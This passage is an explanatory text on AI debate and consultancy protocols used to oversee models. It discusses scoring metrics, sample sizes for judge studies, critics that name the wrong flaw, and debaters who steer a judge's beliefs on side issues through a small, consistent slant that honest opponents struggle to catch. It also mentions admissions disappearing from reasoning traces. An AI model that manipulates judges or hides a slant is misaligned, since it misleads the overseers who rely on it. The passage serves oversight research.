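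log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge fully believes the model in both cases.

In a debate with simultaneous turns and identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the researchers are scoring. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the wrong one must get 0.2, and the difference between their natural logs is about 1.39. The measure therefore depends only on the probability the judge gives the right answer, so it adds little to an ordinary score here. It is more useful for comparing debate with consultancy, or for judging whether a protocol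 would make a good training reward.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had no tools. The models arguing before it were two versions of Claude 3.5, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The table uses a version of the score that ranges from −2 to 2 and avoids the infinite values that logarithms can produce.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
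|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate performed best, but only slightly better than the judge alone. Neither the number of turns nor the choice between simultaneous and sequential speeches made a significant difference. The truth had a larger advantage when debaters were more persuasive, but there was no clear trend in consultancy.

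Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy did so badly because conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants' instructions also told them that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The instructions for debaters, which the researchers also used for single arguments, did not say this. Some of the difference may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

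The published averages combine models with and without calculators, so they don't show how much the calculator helped. To test tool access as a disclosure rule, an experimenter would run the same debates with and without a calculator for the judge.

The measure is less informative when the judge scores high alone, as it did here. A judge that already knows most of the answers rewards a model for agreeing with it, so the truth appears to have a large advantage under any protocol. A designer should therefore compare the result with the judge-alone score and include questions that the judge often gets wrong. The method also relies on models that lie convincingly when instructed to. An average can hide rare disasters, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also examine the worst scores.

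### How many judgments a test needs

In the bridge example, sharing raised accuracy from 75% to 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for checking whether a test is large enough to detect such a difference. For true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each condition needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

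independent judgments. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the rule has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 75% and 80%, the answer is about 1,090 judgments per condition. Telling 75% from 85% takes only about 250, but telling 75% from 77% takes about 7,150.

Most experiments with human judges are much smaller. The main test by Khan and colleagues had about 240 judgments per protocol, roughly enough to detect a difference of 10 points if every judgment is independent. But these judgments all concerned the same 47 questions.

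Several people who read the same debate see the same good or bad arguments, so their verdicts tend to agree. Naqvi and colleagues give a correction for this, called the design effect. If *m* people judge each debate, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if verdicts on the same debate are no more alike than verdicts on different debates, and 1 if they are always identical. With ten judges per debate and an ICC of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The test then needs about 4,030 judgments of 403 debates in each condition. Collecting 1,090 judgments from 109 debates would be worth only about 295 independent ones.

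The same problem arises when several questions concern the same story or the same bridge. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a reading test with many questions per passage and found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. A test with that much overlap needs about nine times as many questions to be as precise as the naive standard error suggests.

Having an AI judge read each debate several times reduces the randomness in its verdicts, but it cannot replace new questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

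Testing both rules on the same questions helps more, because some questions are hard for the judge under either rule. The analyst compares the two verdicts on each question instead of comparing two averages. If the correlation between those verdicts is 0.5, about 550 questions, each judged once under each rule, are enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 80%. No one should judge the same question under both rules, since they may remember it.

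The designer should fix the sample size in advance, based on the smallest improvement that would make the rule worth adopting. Naqvi and colleagues warn against relying on published effects, because small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate the effect. Testing many rules also produces false positives. Eight rules can be paired in 28 ways, so even if no rule made any difference, one or two comparisons would be expected to look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that corrects for multiple comparisons, accounts for related questions and calculates sample sizes.

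### Whether the critic found the real flaw

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a critic may invent a flaw in a solution that is wrong for a different reason. If the judge believes the critic and rejects the solution, the verdict is still counted as correct in an accuracy test. To detect this, an experimenter needs to know where the real error is.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for this purpose. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and include some legal questions. Experts checked the solutions or arguments and described the errors. For 191 graduate-level science questions, experts reviewed deliberately misleading solutions, rewrote most of them to make the mistakes subtler, and recorded the first wrong step. Doctors reviewing the medical answers spent a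 median of 29 minutes on each question.

Recchia and colleagues had models judge whether a solution was correct or flawed (the "match" task) and identify the same error as the expert (the "error-grading" task). On the science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on the match task but much worse on the error-grading task.

The same data can test a disclosure rule. Suppose that under each of two rules, a judge reads critiques of 100 flawed solutions and rejects 80 of them. The critic names the marked error in 70 of those 80 cases under the first rule, but in only 40 under the second. The judge is equally accurate under both rules, but half of the rejections under the second are based on an objection that missed the marked error. The experimenter should also include correct solutions, to see how often the critic persuades the judge to reject them.

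A yes-or-no mark for each critique loses some information. *Counsel* (2026) uses three labels: the critic locates a real error and gives the right reason, locates a real error but gives a poor reason, or points to no real error. A critique with the second label may still help a judge who can work out the right reason.

Flawed arguments are harder to catch when they reach the right verdict. In the programming data, the human baseline for identifying an argument's flaw was 60% when the verdict was wrong and 26% when it was right. Recchia and colleagues note that experts often disagreed about the flawed arguments for right verdicts, so some of the difficulty may lie in deciding what counts as the error.

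*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 reasoning traces and found that 24 of the 154 with a correct final answer contained a mistake. A critic that objects to one of these 24 traces may be right even though the final answer is correct, so an experimenter should score the answer and the reasoning separately.

Even expert marking can miss errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted false claims and then reviewed 25 answers that avoided the planted claim but that AI judges had still flagged. None of the flags was clearly a false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained a different, real error. A person should therefore check any objection that matches no marked error before treating it as a false alarm.

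FindTheFlaws is also limited because many of its errors are artificial and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Leading models from early 2025 matched or beat the human baselines on most of its datasets, so the data are now most useful for tests with weaker judges.

### What else the transcript conveys

Even when the verdict is correct and the reasons are sound, a debater can choose which accurate points to make and how to present them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that a correct verdict does not limit what else the judge may learn from the transcript. They use four terms:

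- The **task objective** is what the protocol rewards, such as winning the debate.
- A **latent objective** is any other effect that a debater wants the exchange to have.
- **Task-admissible latent optimisation** means pursuing a latent objective while keeping performance on the task above a set level.
- **Hidden-hypothesis disclosure** is the amount of information that the judge's view of the debate contains about a matter the judge was not asked to decide.

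In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but may also form an opinion about who is to blame. The opponent has little reason to contest the suggestion about maintenance, because it doesn't affect who wins the debate.

Holland and colleagues measure disclosure as

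*I*(*Q*; *V* | *X*),

where *Q* is the hidden matter, *V* is everything the judge sees and *X* is the question under debate. This quantity, called conditional mutual information, is zero when the debate contains no information about *Q* beyond what the question already gives.

They apply the idea to a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one side estimates the probability of each step in a computation and the other may challenge an estimate. Honest estimates vary a little, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. This leaves room for a slight but consistent slant. If the slant has size Δ and the debate has *T* steps, disclosure is at least proportional to

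*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hidden matter.

A large slant conveys more per step, but an honest opponent is likely to catch it, and the debater then loses. Over a long debate, even a slant small enough to have almost no effect on who wins can convey a lot. Up to the limit, doubling the number of steps doubles the guaranteed disclosure. Shorter debates therefore reduce this risk, although they may leave less time to settle the question.

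The proposed remedy is a consistency check, which lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* steps as well as the error in a single step. Averaging helps reveal a consistent slant because honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps. The smallest detectable slant shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, so a window of 100 steps can expose a slant about a tenth as large as a single step can. When the claim under debate is true, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable slant of the kind studied wins less than 1% of the time.

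The check makes more work for the judge, who must examine every step in the window after a challenge. With a window of 100, this takes about 200 times as many samples as checking a single step. The debaters' work per step stays the same. The guarantee covers only this kind of persistent slant and does not make the transcript confidential.

The result is mathematical, and Holland and colleagues did not test language models. Their measure also counts harmless or useful information. A judge may be better off knowing about poor maintenance, for example. To test for the problem in practice, an experimenter could ask judges about side issues before and after a debate. If judges reach the same correct verdict but their views on blame depend on which model argued the case, the model is influencing their beliefs beyond the verdict.

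### Finding the fault in a rule

The table lists common warning signs, the likely fault in the disclosure rule behind each one, and a test that would confirm that fault. Each test changes only one part of the protocol.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does worse with debate than alone | The judge cannot check what the sides claim | Let the judge search the source, and see whether accuracy recovers |
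| The honest side loses mainly when only its opponent held the decisive document | The sides do not have to share evidence | Copy all retrieved material to both sides and rerun the same questions |
| Debate beats one consultant but not two separate ones | Access to the opponent's speeches adds nothing | Hide each side's speeches from the other and compare accuracy |
| Important evidence usually appears in the last speech | The timing rule lets a side avoid a reply | Allow one more reply and count how many verdicts change |
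| Judges approve more answers during training, but fewer are correct | The rewards reveal the judge's weaknesses | Have a judge that never supplied rewards assess the same transcripts |
| The judge rejects flawed solutions, but the critic names the wrong error | The judge is deferring to the critic's verdict | Show some judges the verdict without the reasons and compare accuracy |
| Admissions disappear from reasoning traces during training | Opponents can read the traces | Repeat the training with the traces hidden and compare how often admissions occur |
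| Verdicts are correct, but judges' views on side issues shift in the direction one model favours | The rule controls the verdict but not what else the transcript conveys | Have a different model argue the same side, and ask judges the same side questions |
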